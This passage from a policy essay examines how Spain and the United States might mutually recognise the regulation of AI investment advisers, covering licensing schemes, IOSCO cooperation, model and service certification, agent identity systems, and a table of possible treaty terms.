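Trager and colleagues had in mind powerful models that could endanger public safety, though they thought the approach could apply more broadly. They also assumed that leading AI states would soon require licences or something similar. The United States has not, so a strict version of the scheme would oblige Spain to block ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few governments would do that over investment advice. The scheme is also vulnerable if a large market leaves, which Trager and colleagues concede could lead others to follow.

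Trager and colleagues' scheme has drawn few direct replies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contrasts it with a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would monitor companies and computing facilities and might inspect them itself. Inspectors could plausibly watch a few dozen large data centres, but not every start-up that builds an adviser on someone else's model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier proposal for an international AI organisation, predicted that states would resist handing over decisions, at least initially. Trager and colleagues' scheme partly meets that objection, since national regulators would still deal with their own companies.

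Securities regulators already cooperate in a less ambitious way through IOSCO, their international organisation. Under its main cooperation agreement, about 130 regulators help each other obtain records for investigations, including those into unlicensed advice. Spain's CNMV and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both belong, so the CNMV could ask the SEC to help obtain the California company's records even though no treaty recognises the company's licence. In 2020 IOSCO also published good practices for regulators that rely on each other's rules. These practices favour comparing the rules' results over their wording.

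IOSCO's March 2025 report on AI in capital markets described how firms use AI, including for automated advice, and the risks, but left any recommendations for a later phase. IOSCO does not appear to have proposed that members recognise each other's AI rules. Agreeing on when an assistant's answer counts as advice would be a more useful first step, because recognition can't work without that agreement.

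### Recognising the model's safety evaluation

Spain could instead accept another country's tests of the underlying model. Article 39 of the AI Act allows something similar. A testing body from a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of a European assessment body if it meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. As under the older testing agreements, the foreign laboratory checks against European rules.

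No agreement of this kind appears to exist for AI yet, and one would have limited effect. For most listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the Act lets providers assess their own systems, so there is no outside certificate to recognise. The Madrid saver's assistant is not high-risk, so it does not need this assessment.

Private certification may be easier to extend. National accreditation bodies accept each other's approval of certifiers and laboratories through two international networks, IAF and ILAC. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes these networks as the infrastructure for mutual recognition, but notes that they still have to be extended to AI.

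Agreeing on what the certificates would mean is harder. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that one model may get different results under different risk categories, benchmarks and red-team tasks, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It also used public information to assess 24 countries, and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing decisions across borders. It scored all three together, so the figure does not show which arrangements are missing.

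Countries also disagree about which models to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of its 20 jurisdictions define general-purpose AI. Fifteen of them define it by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold. A certificate from one country might therefore cover a model that another country does not regulate, or omit one that the other country does.

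A shared safety test would still be worth having, because developers would not have to repeat it in every country. But it would do little to protect savers, because a model that refuses every request for help with a weapon can still recommend a fund to someone who needs her money in two months.

### Recognising the advice service

The two states could instead test the finished service on an agreed set of simulated clients and accept each other's results. The nearest precedent is the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit of a manufacturer covers the requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Each regulator still decides how to respond to the auditor's findings.

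The usual objection is that an AI model changes after approval. A provider may replace the model behind an assistant several times a year and can alter its instructions overnight, so a certificate issued in March may no longer describe the service in June. American medical device law partly solves this problem by letting a manufacturer ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes in advance, including the tests each change must pass. Under a similar plan, the provider of an AI adviser would retest it on the agreed clients after every change, report the results to both regulators and restore the old version if the new one did worse.

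*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) suggests emphasising governance criteria that stay useful over time, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting technical criteria as AI changes. Certificates based mainly on governance would last longer and be easy for a foreign regulator to interpret. But they would not be enough to protect savers, because a company with well-trained developers can still release a model that gives bad advice. The host state would also have to test anything that depends on local law, such as tax advice.

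### Recognising an agent

If the saver's agent places an order in another country, the broker there needs to know who is responsible for it. EU member states must accept each other's approved electronic identities when people use public services online, but this is only a partial precedent because an agent is not a person. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that a credential can establish what an agent is but not what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Many copies can also run at once. The three researchers found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so two countries could recognise each other's credentials and still disagree about who is liable.

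China has built a national system for this. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the organisations that run it, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person without learning which agents she has, and another state body, the State Information Center, registers her agents without learning who she is. A shop learns only that the agent belongs to a verified person. To identify her, a legal authority must compel both bodies to hand over their information. He, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to compel both can identify anyone, so the protection depends more on the law than on the technology. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026.

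From this, He and colleagues predict that the agent economy will split between countries with the rule of law and countries without it. Suppose a saver's agent is registered in Spain and buys from a seller in a country where courts do not restrain the police. If that country asks who owns the agent, Spain must refuse unless the request meets Spanish standards of due process. Sellers there would then have less reason to deal with Spanish agents, because they could not trace a buyer who cheated them.

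Nobody has tested the prediction, and the record of data transfers supports only part of it. The CJEU did withdraw recognition because American law gave Europeans too few remedies, but each time companies found other legal grounds for sending the data and governments negotiated a replacement. Recognition between countries with different legal safeguards may be unstable for years without ending. A split seems more likely for tracing requests than for ordinary purchases, where a seller can ask for payment in advance.

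### An agreement that would cover the Madrid saver

Suppose Spain and the United States negotiated an agreement on AI investment advice. Spain could probably sign on its own, within limits, because MiFID leaves retail access for non-EU firms largely to member states. But the California company would gain no right to serve clients in France. The agreement would need at least the following terms.

| Term | Nearest precedent | What it would mean for the saver |
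|---|---|---|
| Both states treat a personal recommendation as regulated advice, whatever the tool's label | None for AI | The assistant's "yes" counts as advice |
| The home state licenses a named company, and the host state registers it | British–Swiss agreement | She can find the company on a Spanish register |
| The client's state sets the rules on suitability | Nurses' compact | The assistant must ask when she needs the money and how much she can lose |
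| The provider retests the service after each change and reports to both regulators | Advance approval of changes to medical devices | The version that advised her has passed the agreed test |
| The host regulator can obtain records and stop new business | British–Swiss agreement | The CNMV can read the conversation, with her consent |
| The client can complain at home, and the provider keeps insurance or money there | GDPR for complaints, but not for payment | She complains in Spanish and can collect an award |
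| Withdrawal requires notice and an orderly end to existing services | British–Swiss agreement | She has time to save her records and find another adviser |

If she had planned to use 30,000 of her 40,000 euros as a deposit on a flat in a year, the suitability rules would have required the assistant to ask about such plans. It should then have advised against moving everything into the fund. If it said yes anyway and she lost 4,000 euros, the Spanish complaints body could compare the transcript with the rules and order the company to pay. If she did not need the money for twenty years and lost some only because the market fell, the advice may have been suitable, and she would then receive nothing.

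Redress is the hardest term to agree. The British–Swiss treaty avoided the problem by excluding ordinary savers and having wealthy clients told that the British ombudsman could not help them. An American company advising savers in Spain would have to accept the decisions of a Spanish complaints body, and American courts might be slow to enforce them. The Data Privacy Framework suggests a workable arrangement, in which the company would publicly promise to honour the decisions and breaking that promise would violate American consumer protection law. Insurance payable in Spain would be more dependable, because the saver would not have to rely on an agency in Washington to enforce the promise.

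Neither side has an obvious reason to start. The California company already answers Spaniards' questions without a licence, so the agreement would add duties and give it only the access it has in practice. That would change only if Spain began treating the answers as unlicensed advice and the company had enough Spanish business for this to matter. A licensed American automated adviser that accepts only American residents has more to gain, and would probably be the first to use such an agreement.
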